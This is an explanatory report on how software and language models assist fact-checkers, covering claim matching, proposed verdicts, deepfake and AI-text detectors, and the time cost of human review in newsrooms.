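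The 6.5 per cent figure doesn't measure how much work matching saves in total. It counts only articles that both organisations published, so it misses any work saved when someone at Snopes found PolitiFact's check and dropped the subject. It also leaves out repeats of claims an organisation had checked itself, and checks by the many other fact-checkers. *Specious Sites* (2023), which looked at checks that PolitiFact, Reuters and the Associated Press published in 2022, concludes that the three were duplicating effort and often checked the same narratives. A narrative is broader than a single claim, so both studies may be right.

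Fact-checkers who do find an earlier verdict can usually rely on it. After allowing for different rating scales, wording and timing, Lee and colleagues found only one real contradiction among the 749 matches. However, software that copies an earlier verdict may repeat one that is out of date. On April 9, 2021, Snopes checked a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID vaccine days before his heart attack and rated it "Unproven". Three days later, PolitiFact rated it "False".

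An earlier check can help even when it covered a different claim. The evidence Snopes used to show that five people died at the Capitol also refutes the claim that only one did. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) extracts individual pieces of evidence from old fact-checks, rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own, and tests whether they help a model judge other claims. This could save research time on many more claims than exact matching, but a fact-checker would still have to check that the old evidence was current.

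### From a claim to a proposed verdict

If nobody has checked the claim, software can gather evidence and judge whether it supports or contradicts the claim. This judgement is a proposed verdict until a person reviews it. Systems differ, but most of the work falls into six steps.

1. **Rewrite the claim.** The software breaks it into questions that it can search for. The claim that 90 per cent of people in hospital with COVID were unvaccinated, for example, needs a country, a date and a definition of "unvaccinated".
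2. **Search.** It turns the questions into queries and collects documents. *OpenFC* (2026) instructs its model to look for evidence on both sides and to ignore anything that appeared after a set date.
3. **Filter the sources.** It discards documents that are irrelevant or come from unreliable publishers.
4. **Judge each document.** A language model decides whether the document supports the claim.
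5. **Combine the judgements.** A rule or another model turns them into one verdict.
6. **Explain.** The software writes up its reasons, with links to the evidence.

Some systems repeat these steps. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes one that summarises what it has found and searches again if it needs more. It runs on a small model that would be cheap for a newsroom. It gave the right verdict on 76.4 per cent of the claims in AVeriTeC, a standard collection of real-world claims, beating earlier systems built on much larger models.

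Other researchers have given a model the written methods of professionals. The system in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) consults guides that rank sources on four levels, advise on tracing a statistic to its origin and set rules for handling denials. One guide requires a search for counter-evidence before any verdict, and another explains when to stop looking.

Software can now complete the last step by writing a full article. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes one of the event's tasks, in which teams' software had to write an article from a claim, the fact-checkers' verdict and a set of sources. Judges assessed, among other things, how accurately the article cited the sources and how much of the evidence it covered. A good draft could save hours of writing, but the software might also write a persuasive article for a wrong verdict, which would make the mistake harder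 for an editor to spot.

Readers should also be able to repeat the check. The International Fact-Checking Network sets the field's standards, and its code requires members to describe their sources in enough detail for readers to do so, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of automated methods. The code does not require proof that the cited evidence leads to the verdict, though *SoK* proposes that it should. For now, the person reviewing a machine's article has to open the links and decide whether the evidence supports the verdict.

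### RealTiCheck and the seven fact-checkers

*Automated Fact Checking in the News Room* (Miranda, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes an early trial at the BBC, in which 11 journalists tried a system on 67 claims. The system searched a collection of news articles and labelled sentences as supporting the claim, refuting it or merely related to it. The journalists judged 58 per cent of these labels correct. Only 42 per cent of the system's overall verdicts were right, and only 26 per cent of its "refuted" verdicts were. The journalists still thought the system had potential.

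Today's language models are far better at this kind of reading. One of the most relevant recent tests is of RealTiCheck, which Arya and colleagues presented in November 2026. It uses large language models and web search to find news reports about a claim, then decides whether they support the claim. The researchers built it for recent claims, for which evidence may be thin and still changing.

On benchmarks, which are standard collections of claims with known answers, RealTiCheck achieved a macro-F1 of 0.81. The formula for F1, which combines precision and recall, is:

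F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A system with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of 0.64, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.70. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, here "supported" and "not supported". This stops a system from scoring well by always giving the more common answer. If 90 of 100 claims were supported, a program that always answered "supported" would be right 90 per cent of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.47.

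Filtering the sources, as fact-checkers do when they search by hand, improved the results considerably. Using only mainstream news raised macro-F1 by 5.9 per cent, using only relevant documents raised it by 14.7 per cent, and doing both raised it by 19.1 per cent.

The researchers then hired seven professional fact-checkers for a six-day study and compared their verdicts on 174 claims, each less than 24 hours old, with RealTiCheck's. The result depended on the evidence threshold, the share of the evidence that has to support a claim before the system labels it supported. If RealTiCheck finds eight relevant articles and three support the claim, the share is 37.5 per cent, so the claim passes at a threshold of 25 per cent and fails at 75 per cent. It would also fail a simple majority vote, which often did worse than a well-chosen threshold. One possible reason is that reports of a new event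 may leave out the detail in question without contradicting it.

At the 75 per cent threshold, RealTiCheck's precision on supported claims was 0.88. At 25 per cent, its F1 on supported claims was 0.83. These are different measures, so they do not show which setting is better overall. A newsroom would choose the higher threshold to limit wrong approvals, or the lower one to recognise as many supported claims as possible. If an editor set aside 50 claims that the system labelled as supported at the higher threshold, about six would be claims that the fact-checkers had not found to be supported.

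Some of the disagreement came from the claims themselves. When the fact-checkers' verdicts were unanimous, RealTiCheck's F1 on supported claims rose to 0.87. The test had only 174 claims, so a few different verdicts could shift any of these scores by a point or more, but it is better evidence than a benchmark because the claims were new and professional fact-checkers judged them.

"Not supported" covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that nobody has reported on yet. A fact-checker needs to know which applies before publishing. RealTiCheck also relies on news reports, which the Central European fact-checkers interviewed by Hrckova and colleagues rarely accepted as evidence. They would use its results as leads and still go to the official figures or documents. The scores measure agreement on verdicts, so they don't show how many hours the tool would save.

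### Where the errors come from

Other tests have been less favourable. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave 15 language models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. The models did poorly on their own, and versions designed to reason at length were barely better. Each model had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. That is much harder than RealTiCheck's choice between two. The models still did poorly with web search but improved when the researchers supplied high-quality evidence. Newer models have since replaced them, but the finding about evidence fits RealTiCheck's gains from filtering.

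A November 2026 study shows more exactly where things go wrong. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tested a system on claims from three datasets, first with a store of selected evidence and then with a much less tidy full collection. It sorted the wrong verdicts by cause:

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Selected evidence | Full collection |
|---|---|---|
| Needed evidence was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
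| Evidence was there, but the system missed or dropped it | 2 | 31 |
| System had all the evidence and misjudged it | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

Nine in ten errors with selected evidence were errors of judgement, while three-quarters of those with the full collection happened because the evidence never reached the model. This comparison is rough because the two columns define complete evidence slightly differently. But for the 39 AVeriTeC claims where the full collection held every page the dataset cited, the system got 26 right with selected evidence and only 13 with the full collection.

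A newsroom reviewer therefore can't just check that the verdict follows from the sources a system lists. The system may have missed the deciding document, and looking for it means repeating part of the research. A correct verdict can also rest on incomplete evidence. On 60 claims for which the full collection lacked a cited page, more than a third of the verdicts were still right. An automatic second check may not help either. The system's own validation step changed 61 verdicts, and 30 of those changes did harm while 11 helped.

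Benchmark scores may also overstate how well models check claims. According to *VeriTaS*, claims from fixed collections end up in the text on which companies train new models, so a model may repeat a published verdict from memory instead of working it out. To avoid this, *VeriTaS* adds new claims every quarter. It has 25,000 so far, from 104 fact-checking organisations and in 54 languages. RealTiCheck avoided most of the problem because its claims were only a day old.

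### Eighty-two images overnight

The boldest recent account comes from Caulfield, who has been building automated fact-checkers for eight years. In November 2026 he left his new agent to check 82 images from the social network X overnight. He had tuned it on a couple of hundred other examples. By morning it was finishing the last checks.

Many of the results relied on earlier fact-checks, often because a new picture was a variation on an old one. Caulfield considers this normal, since he thinks most fact-checking reuses old explanations. Other results needed original research. One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them, and found the publisher's announcement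 that the Xbox version would reach shops in June 2005. In another case, it traced a picture of the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red dress to a 2023 photograph taken on a film set, in which he wore different clothes. Both pictures showed the same paper in his hand and the same white car behind him.

A person might need hours to find such details, if they thought to look for them. Caulfield calls the checks brilliant and says the agent saves hours, but he also writes that its work "requires human validation". He tested a couple of images for a hidden watermark himself because the agent couldn't read it, and that took about 30 seconds.

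He predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process that runs in batches. He expects the profession to thrive.

Caulfield built the agent, chose the images and assessed the results himself. He published a few of the best checks but did not report the number of errors. His examples are good evidence that an agent can now do research that the BBC's system could not do in 2019. They are much weaker evidence about the other 79 images, or about how long someone else would take to validate the checks. At ten minutes each, 82 checks would take nearly 14 hours to review. That might still save time for a newsroom that had meant to check all 82 images, but one that would have picked only the three most important would have more work than before. His forecast also covers how fact-checkers will work, not how much time they will have left for other things.

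### What a search can't settle

Some claims have no published evidence either way, though this is less common than it used to seem. *Hybrid Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a system that searches the web when a structured database has no answer. For claims that a well-known dataset had labelled "not enough information", the system often found evidence that expert reviewers confirmed was valid. But the dataset was built from Wikipedia, so its claims are mostly about things that someone has written down, unlike a rumour about what happened at a hospital last night. *OpenFC* lets its model label the evidence for a claim as inconclusive or conflicting, which is more useful to a fact-checker than a guess but still leaves them with the research to do.

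That research often means asking someone. When Full Fact's software flagged a misreported study of prostate cancer screening, the study's author corrected the claim. RealTiCheck, *OpenFC*'s agent and Caulfield's all work from material already online. Software could draft or send an email to a ministry, but officials would take just as long to reply, and a witness might want to know who was asking. This limit matters particularly for investigations, where reporters spend much of their time obtaining unpublished information.

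Other claims are hard because people disagree about what they mean. Lee and colleagues found only one real contradiction between Snopes and PolitiFact. It concerned Ben Carson, an American politician who had written in 2014 that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should face deportation and lose their citizenship. Both organisations checked a claim that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took him to mean immigrants and rated the claim "Mostly True", while PolitiFact thought he could have meant any American and rated it "Mostly False". Both were reading the same sentence, so more evidence would not have helped. Both also agreed that members of Congress had not raised their salaries by 21 per cent in 2022, but PolitiFact softened its rating to "Mostly False" because members' office budgets had gone up.

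*SoK* finds that automated systems largely leave out two steps, deciding exactly what a claim covers and revising a verdict after publication. A language model can list the possible readings of a sentence, but choosing which one to judge is an editorial decision that the fact-checking organisation has to defend if a politician complains.

Language is a more practical obstacle, and it is shrinking. With a success rate of 86 per cent across languages, the systems can often find a useful check in a language the fact-checker can't read. But in the test data, every match for a Bengali or Urdu post was a check in English, and most of the cross-language pairs involved English, which Peng and colleagues count as a limitation. It is much less clear how well the systems would match an Urdu post to a check in Turkish. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) offered two of its three tasks in several languages,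 drawn from Arabic, English, French, German and Spanish, and its organisers left languages with fewer resources for future years.

Translation doesn't help when there is no evidence to translate. Some countries have only one fact-checker, according to Hrckova and colleagues, so there may be few earlier checks to match and little local reporting to search. A filter that admits only mainstream news could make this worse if it left out small local outlets. Some organisations are building tools for their own regions. Ismail (2026), in *Fighting fake news with AI*, reports that the parent think tank of Dubawa, a west African fact-checking project, has developed tools for local media and the public that focus on African news.

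## Judging whether images, video and text are authentic

A fact-checker assessing a photograph, video or recording has to find out whether someone made or altered it with software, and whether it shows what the caption says. A "deepfake" is realistic material that AI has generated or altered, but many false pictures aren't deepfakes. Early in the war that began in October 2023, most of the images and videos that fact-checkers debunked were real footage from other countries or earlier conflicts, according to Poynter (2023).

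### Three ways to test a picture

A detector is a classifier trained on real and generated images. It checks an uploaded file for statistical traces that image generators leave in the pixels, then returns a score, often a percentage, or a plain yes or no. A low score means it found few of the traces it was trained to recognise. The picture may still come from a newer generator or be a real photograph with a false caption.

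Watermarks and provenance records depend on someone marking the file when they create or edit it. Google's SynthID watermark changes pixels too slightly for people to see, and a matching decoder later looks for those changes. Content Credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, attach a record of the file's origin and edits. Whoever creates the record signs it cryptographically, so later tampering breaks the signature. But *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), points out that a valid record does not prove that the content is true. The record identifies the signer, and the reader has to decide whether to trust them.

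A missing mark proves very little, because many generators never add one (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026, *VendorBench-100*) and editing can remove one that was there. In July 2026, Reuters made 40 images with Meta's new generator and tested them with Meta's own watermark checker. The checker recognised all 40 originals but missed 55 per cent of them after the reporters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size (Vyas and Davis, 2026, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped*). Meta said that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal.

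Finding a mark is much stronger evidence, but it can also mislead. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's SynthID detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them denied this, and Google then updated the detector. Young and colleagues also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make real material look synthetic or synthetic material look real. For instance, someone could use an AI editor to change a trivial detail in a genuine photograph, then cite the resulting mark as proof that the whole picture is fake. The Microsoft report recommends that verification sites show the edited part of a picture.

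Tracing means looking for a picture's first publication. The fact-checker enters the picture, or part of it, into a reverse image search, which finds pages with the same or a similar image. An earlier copy can disprove a claim, since a photograph published in 2019 can't show an attack in 2026. Fact-checkers may also compare the scene with satellite images or ask a reporter who knows the area. Gupta reports in *From Norway to India* that Faktisk Verifiserbar, a Norwegian fact-checking cooperative, used image searches, Google Earth and reporters to debunk a claim about an American missile interception in Iran. If a search finds nothing, the picture may be generated, but it may also be new, or the search engine may have missed the page it came from.

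Tracing is the only one of these methods that helps much in detecting real pictures with false captions. It takes the most time, but software can now do more of it. For example, Caulfield's agent found the original photograph of John Cena.

### How detectors do outside the laboratory

Researchers often compare detectors by AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real image. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

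Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) argued in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* that laboratory tests used outdated fakes and too narrow a range of material. They collected 1,975 images, 45 hours of video and 56 hours of audio that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, mostly on social media or through a free detection service that journalists used. On this material, freely available detectors that had been nearly perfect in the laboratory did little better than guessing. One image detector's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.53. On average, AUC fell by 45 per cent for images and 50 per cent for video.

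Social media platforms also compress and shrink uploaded pictures, which can remove the traces a detector needs. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) found that ordinary compression or image enhancement could significantly reduce detectors' performance. *LITE* (November 2026) still described reliable detection across real-world conditions as an open challenge.

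Commercial tools did better in Chandra and colleagues' test. The best versions available in December 2024 correctly classified about 82 per cent of images, 78 per cent of videos and 89 per cent of audio. The researchers estimated that trained analysts would get at least 90 per cent right, because their own labellers disagreed less than 10 per cent of the time. But the labellers could search for a picture's source, while the detectors had only the file. Shashank Chouhan, an editor whom Gupta quotes, expects AI to become "more accurate than the human eye", but even then it might not outperform good analysts, who also use other evidence, such as a picture's source.

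The best image tool had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.71, so it missed many fakes but rarely flagged a real picture. Those figures imply that about 60 per cent of the images were fake and that the tool wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of the real ones. If a picture desk ran 1,000 submitted photographs through it and ten were fake, the tool would catch about seven fakes and wrongly flag about ten genuine pictures, so most of its alarms would be false. A much larger share would be correct if the desk used the tool only on pictures that already looked suspicious.

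Detection tools also differ greatly in accuracy. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested commercial detectors in September 2025 on political images and videos from social media. Accuracy ranged from 49 to 94 per cent on images and from 45 to 77 per cent on videos. About four in five of the videos were fake, so labelling every video fake would have been more accurate than using any of the three video tools. Several vendors advertised accuracy of more than 98 per cent, yet four of the nine image tools scored below 65 per cent.

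In July 2026, Deshmukh and colleagues published a test of 36 systems on 100 images, 79 fake and 21 real, chosen for their difficulty. Neural Defend, a commercial service, caught nearly all the fakes but wrongly flagged three real images as fake. It took about a fifth of a second per image. Reality Defender caught 84 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged two real images. Three other commercial services flagged no real images but caught only 25 to 35 per cent of the fakes. One general-purpose language model flagged all 21 real images.

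Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that users could plausibly trust the two leading tools without human review. That seems too generous for a newsroom, which would have rejected two or three genuine pictures out of 21 by relying on them. But the test used unusually hard images, so a newsroom's own error rate could be quite different.

### Why an editor can't check a score

Software that proposes a verdict on a written claim can list its sources for an editor to open, but a detector may return only "73 per cent AI". The editor can't look up the evidence behind that number, and could easily mistake it for a 73 per cent chance that the picture is fake. The real chance depends partly on how common fakes are among the pictures the newsroom tests. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) adds that users need to know what data a detector was trained on and when it was last updated, which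 most online tools don't adequately explain.

Choosing a better threshold is hard too. Lin and colleagues point out that users would need pictures they already knew to be real or fake, and that the best threshold may change as generators do. In their test, GPT-5, a language model since replaced by newer ones, had an AUC of 0.97 on images. But at its usual threshold, it was less accurate across images and videos combined than a program that labelled everything fake.

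Checking an image with a second detector may only add to the confusion. In spring 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, gave five tools 15 genuine photographs related to the Iran war, along with two edited versions of each. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) report in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* that at least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images. The tools wrongly flagged the genuine photographs in 10 of 75 tests, or 13 per cent. ScamAI made six of those errors, while Hive and Sightengine made none. But Sightengine caught only five of the 15 images in which NewsGuard had used AI to change the photograph's meaning, for example by adding smoke to a nuclear site.

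Some of the disagreement was about what counts as an AI image. NewsGuard also asked AI tools to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary background details, and the detectors flagged between 27 and 93 per cent of the results. A detector that flags such a picture has correctly found traces of AI, but the editor wants to know whether the picture misleads people, and someone has to compare it with the original to find out.

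### A false alarm in October 2023

In October 2023, Israel's official Twitter account posted a photograph that it said showed the burnt body of a baby killed in Hamas's attack. The commentator Ben Shapiro shared it. Jackson Hinkle, who had more than half a million followers, then posted a screenshot of a free detector called AI or Not, which had labelled the photograph as AI-generated. The claim spread widely, and people used it to suggest that Israel was publishing AI-generated misinformation. The technology news site 404 Media ran the photograph through the detector and got the same result, according to its article *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors*.

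The detector, AI or Not, was almost certainly wrong about the photograph. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, found that a table leg and a screw had straight lines that generators then struggled to produce. The shadows were also consistent with a single light source overhead. His classifiers rated the photograph as real, as did four other detectors that 404 Media tried. AI or Not labelled another photograph of the same body as real.

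Farid had good evidence that the photograph was not AI-generated, but he could not say what it showed or when it was taken. He told 404 Media that a coroner would have to identify what was in it. Israel's description of the picture therefore still needed checking. Correcting one free, nearly instant result took a forensic expert, several more tools and a reporter's time.

The photograph came from a government, but detectors have also misjudged news photographs. Another detector rated a real New York Times picture of a Palestinian journalist killed in Gaza as 52 per cent likely to be artificial. When the newspaper tested more than a dozen detectors and chatbots in February 2026, some still questioned or flagged a real photograph from the war, according to DIYPhotography's *This Is Why We Still Can’t Trust AI Image Detectors 100%*.

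During the Iran war, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumours that he was dead. Social media users replied with a result from the detector Hive, which gave a 96.9 per cent probability that the video was AI-generated, and claimed this proved he had been killed. Other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was genuine. Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit probably caused the detector's error. Fact-checkers then had to deal with two false claims, the original rumour and the supposed proof from the detector.

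### Screening submitted text

Editors have also begun to screen articles and comments from outside contributors for AI writing. One reason is the case of Margaux Blanchard, a supposed freelance journalist who used AI to pitch invented features and got some of them published. Press Gazette, the British trade publication that exposed the case, launched a screening tool called Made by Humans in September 2026. The tool combines commercial detectors, including Pangram and Identifai, and covers text, images, video and audio, according to Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*. Publishers can build it into their publishing systems so that it warns editors before they publish something suspicious.

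Text is harder to mark than pictures. Paraphrasing can defeat any text watermark, according to Young and colleagues, and detection is less reliable on short passages, such as a two-sentence comment from a supposed expert. Only some formats, such as PDFs and Office documents, can carry secure provenance records, so an editor who receives an article in the body of an email will usually have to rely on a classifier.

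Even a low rate of false alarms could cause trouble. Suppose a newsroom receives 500 articles written by people and ten by AI. A tool that caught nine of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the human ones would flag 14 articles, five of them by writers who had done nothing wrong. The editor would have to ask all 14 writers for notes or drafts, or risk accusing someone unfairly. Searching for an earlier copy is unlikely to help, because an original article doesn't have one.

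Even a correct flag does not show that an article is false. A reporter may have used AI to tidy the English in an accurate story, and people can invent sources without any software. Editors can test an article more directly by calling the people named in it, whether or not the tool has flagged it.

In a Press Gazette survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, 64 per cent said their publication had no reliable way to check for unauthorised AI use. Screening would be a new task for many of these newsrooms, so it would not directly free any hours. It could still be worth doing if it prevented a retraction, which takes time and damages the publication.

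### The extra work that fakes create

Generated material also gives fact-checkers more to check. Aos Fatos, a Brazilian fact-checking organisation, checked 619 claims in 2025, and 16 per cent of them involved AI-generated content, up from 7 per cent in 2024. Much of the growth came from fabricated visuals. Its founder, Tai Nalon, gave the figures at a conference covered in the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026).

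Sixteen per cent of 619 is about 99 claims. At the 2024 rate there would have been about 43, so the increase added roughly 56 checks. If each took a day, as ClaimBuster's developers estimate for a typical article, the added work would be 56 working days. A detector that saved two hours on each of the 99 checks would save about 25 working days, less than half of the added work.

This calculation is rough. Some of the AI-generated fakes may have replaced older kinds of fake that Aos Fatos would have had to check anyway. Aos Fatos may also have checked fewer other claims to make time for the AI-generated ones, so that its staff worked no longer than before.

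Fact-checkers outside Brazil also face this problem. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 49.6 per cent of organisations called deepfakes and synthetic media a major challenge, and another 42.3 per cent a moderate one. The survey covered 141 organisations in 71 countries, more than three-quarters of the network's signatories. In the same survey, 44.5 per cent said a shortage of reliable tools was one of their difficulties in using AI. The survey did not measure how many hours organisations spent on deepfakes and synthetic media.

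Better detectors would not remove all of this work. Clara Jiménez Cruz, who runs the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita, said at the same conference as Nalon that AI had made the job more demanding, and that her team often had to respond to viral content that was obviously AI-generated. A detector saves almost no time when everyone in the newsroom can already see that a picture is fake. Someone still has to publish an explanation for the public while people are sharing the picture.

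## How work is divided between people and software, and what review costs

Someone usually has to read a tool's list, edit its draft or open its sources, and the time this takes depends partly on how the newsroom divides the work.

### Dividing the work

In the simplest arrangement, software ranks items and people decide what to do with them, as with Full Fact's morning list. A bad suggestion near the top wastes a few seconds of a fact-checker's time, which is a smaller problem than a claim worth checking that nobody may ever read because it was ranked near the bottom.

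Software can also settle the cases that score above a threshold and pass the rest to people. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a test of this on research papers by AI agents, in which an automatic checker tried to trace each reported number to the experiment behind it. A cautious checker approved 23 per cent of the claims, and more than 90 per cent of those approvals were right. Most of the other 77 per cent were traceable too, so the paper recommends sending them all to people for review instead of treating them as failures.

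Another option is for software to write a draft and a person to edit it. Fjell-Ljom, a small local newspaper in Norway, has used AI on hundreds of stories since January 2026 to summarise documents, rework press releases, draft articles and suggest headlines. Two of its editors write in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (Lillegjære and Vold, 2026) that the models did much of what the paper asked, but also invented quotations, mixed up dates and sums, and drew firmer conclusions than the sources supported. Several times, a model summarising the minutes of a meeting included quotations, although the minutes contained none. The content of the quotations wasn't exactly wrong, but nobody had said those words. Having the model then check the quotations in its answer reduced the problem.

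Some newsrooms use a second model to check the first model's work before a journalist sees it. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, the first model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system, according to *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026). A journalist checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

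If VG's rate is also one in six, its journalists avoid reading roughly 33 rejected suggestions a day. At a minute each, that saves the newsroom about half an hour a day. The benefit could be smaller, because Trattner doesn't report how many of the rejected suggestions were bad, or how many bad ones got through.

Review can also happen outside the newsroom. On the social network X, software writes corrections to posts and volunteers rate them.

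### When a person should check

A newsroom should pass a case to a person when the expected cost of the machine's error exceeds the cost of review:

chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of review

Suppose a check takes five minutes. If a mistake would take ten minutes to fix, the check is worthwhile only when the machine is wrong more than half the time. If a mistake would take two people a full working day to fix, or about 960 minutes in total, the check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above about 0.5 per cent.

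The rule also shows when a newsroom can safely skip review. If 10 per cent of a checker's approvals were wrong, skipping a five-minute check would make sense only if each error took less than 50 minutes to deal with. Proposed verdicts take longer to review, and errors in them take longer to deal with. At RealTiCheck's stricter threshold, about 12 per cent of its "supported" labels were wrong by the fact-checkers' judgement. If reviewing each one took an hour, review would be worthwhile once a wrong verdict took more than about eight hours to deal with. Handling complaints and corrections after a false verdict on a politician could easily take that long, even before counting the harm to readers or to the politician.

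Newsrooms can only estimate these quantities. Damage to a reputation is hard to express in minutes, and a model's score may not match the true chance that it is right. The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every mistake. If they catch only half, review prevents only half the expected loss.

Fjell-Ljom uses a version without numbers, in which a person has the last word whenever a task needs journalistic judgement or an assessment of sources, or when an error would have serious consequences. The newspaper prefers fixed rules to generative AI where they can do the job. Lillegjære and Vold found that errors arose when the task was unclear, when the model lacked context or when nobody had decided where a person must check.

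### Timing a news summary

To work out the net time saved on a single task, a newsroom needs to know how often the machine's version needs fixing and how long each fix takes:

net time saved = manual time − review time − (chance of an error × time to fix it)

Christoph Trattner, a professor of information science at the University of Bergen, asked three Norwegian news organisations what human review costs them. None had measured it, but an editor at Bergens Tidende, a regional daily, gave him estimates for one task. The newspaper's reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. AI writes a short version of each finished story, which the reporter checks first and then an editor.

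A reporter takes three to five minutes to write a summary by hand. Checking the machine's summary takes the reporter between a few seconds and two minutes, and the editor another minute or two. About one in ten of the machine's summaries needs a fix. The editor did not say how long fixes take, so the table below assumes that each takes as long as writing the summary from scratch. That is probably too long, since the usual problems are clumsy grammar and a missing main point. The middle column uses values roughly halfway between the extremes.

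| Minutes per story | Least favourable | Middle | Most favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Reporter's check | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Editor's check | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Average time on fixes | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Net time saved** | **−1.3** | **1.1** | **3.4** |
| **Net time saved if the editor would have read a handwritten version anyway** | **0.7** | **2.6** | **4.4** |

If the editor's check is new work, the result ranges from a loss of 1.3 minutes to a saving of 3.4 minutes per story, or from a loss of 26 minutes to a saving of 68 minutes a day over 20 stories. If the editor would have spent just as long reading a handwritten summary, the check adds no time, and the newsroom would save between 14 and 88 minutes a day.

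Both calculations assume that a reporter would otherwise have written the summary. If the newspaper would have published the story without one, the software adds a few minutes' work per story, though readers get a summary.

These estimates come from one editor and concern summaries rather than fact-checks. Trattner also discloses that Bergens Tidende and its owner, Schibsted Media, help fund the research centre he directs, and that he is preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom.

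The editor told Trattner that the summaries almost never contained hallucinations, meaning statements that a model has made up. But Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, called hallucinations "surprisingly common". Trattner points out that she meant AI-generated content in general, while the editor meant one narrow task. Tests of summarising also find a fair number of errors. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 ranking in which the latest models from four big AI companies had hallucination rates ranging from 6.5 to 19.2 per cent, even though each model was given the source document.

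If one in five short summaries needed a fix instead of one in ten, corrections would take only 0.3 to 0.5 minutes more per story on average, provided that someone noticed the errors. The error rate matters much more for fact-checks, because fixing one can mean hours of new research.

### Who does the checking

Trattner's main conclusion is that checking takes little time for whoever did the original work. A Bergens Tidende reporter has just finished the story, so they notice a missing point or an invented detail immediately. Someone who hadn't worked on the story would have to read it first.

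He contrasts this with two surveys of office workers. The software company Workday surveyed 3,200 employees who used AI at large companies, and they reported that rework took up nearly 40 per cent of the time AI saved them. Researchers at BetterUp and Stanford surveyed 1,150 American employees, who reported spending nearly two hours dealing with each piece of "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't. The surveys cover longer documents and rely on people's own estimates, so they aren't directly comparable with a newsroom summary. Still, office workers often have to check work they didn't do, and must first find out what the right answer would look like.

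Reviewing a machine's research can take a fact-checker almost as long as doing the research. At Full Fact, even a colleague's piece takes almost as much work to review as to write. Suppose a check takes eight hours by hand, the machine's version takes six hours to review, and one in five of those versions needs four more hours of work. The average would be 6.8 hours, a saving of 1.2 hours per check.

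8 − 6 − (0.2 × 4) = 1.2 hours saved

If better links and notes cut the review to two hours, the saving would rise to 5.2 hours. Removing every error but leaving the review at six hours would save only two hours. For this kind of work, making a tool's output easier to check could save more time than making it more accurate.

Full Fact would also need colleagues to review a check written by a person, so some of those six hours might not be extra work. But a human author can tell the reviewers which documents were useless and why one source seemed doubtful. If software has done all the research, no one in the newsroom knows the evidence that well, and the first reviewer has to learn it.

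### When a crowd does the checking

Community Notes is X's system for adding corrections and context to posts. Volunteers write short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes too, with people still doing all the rating. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025.

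At first, eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 per cent of the Community Notes that the public saw each day, according to a Tow Center analysis in Columbia Journalism Review. By June 2026, one AI system called the Community Writer was producing 52 per cent, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who wrote that paper, work on Community Notes and built the system.

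The Community Writer runs several automatic checks before any volunteer sees a note. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note, and two language models research those posts and draft notes. Other models discard drafts that seem unhelpful, repeat a recent mistake or cite a source that doesn't match the picture in the post. Once volunteers start rating a note, another model tracks the ratings and deletes the note if it seems unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

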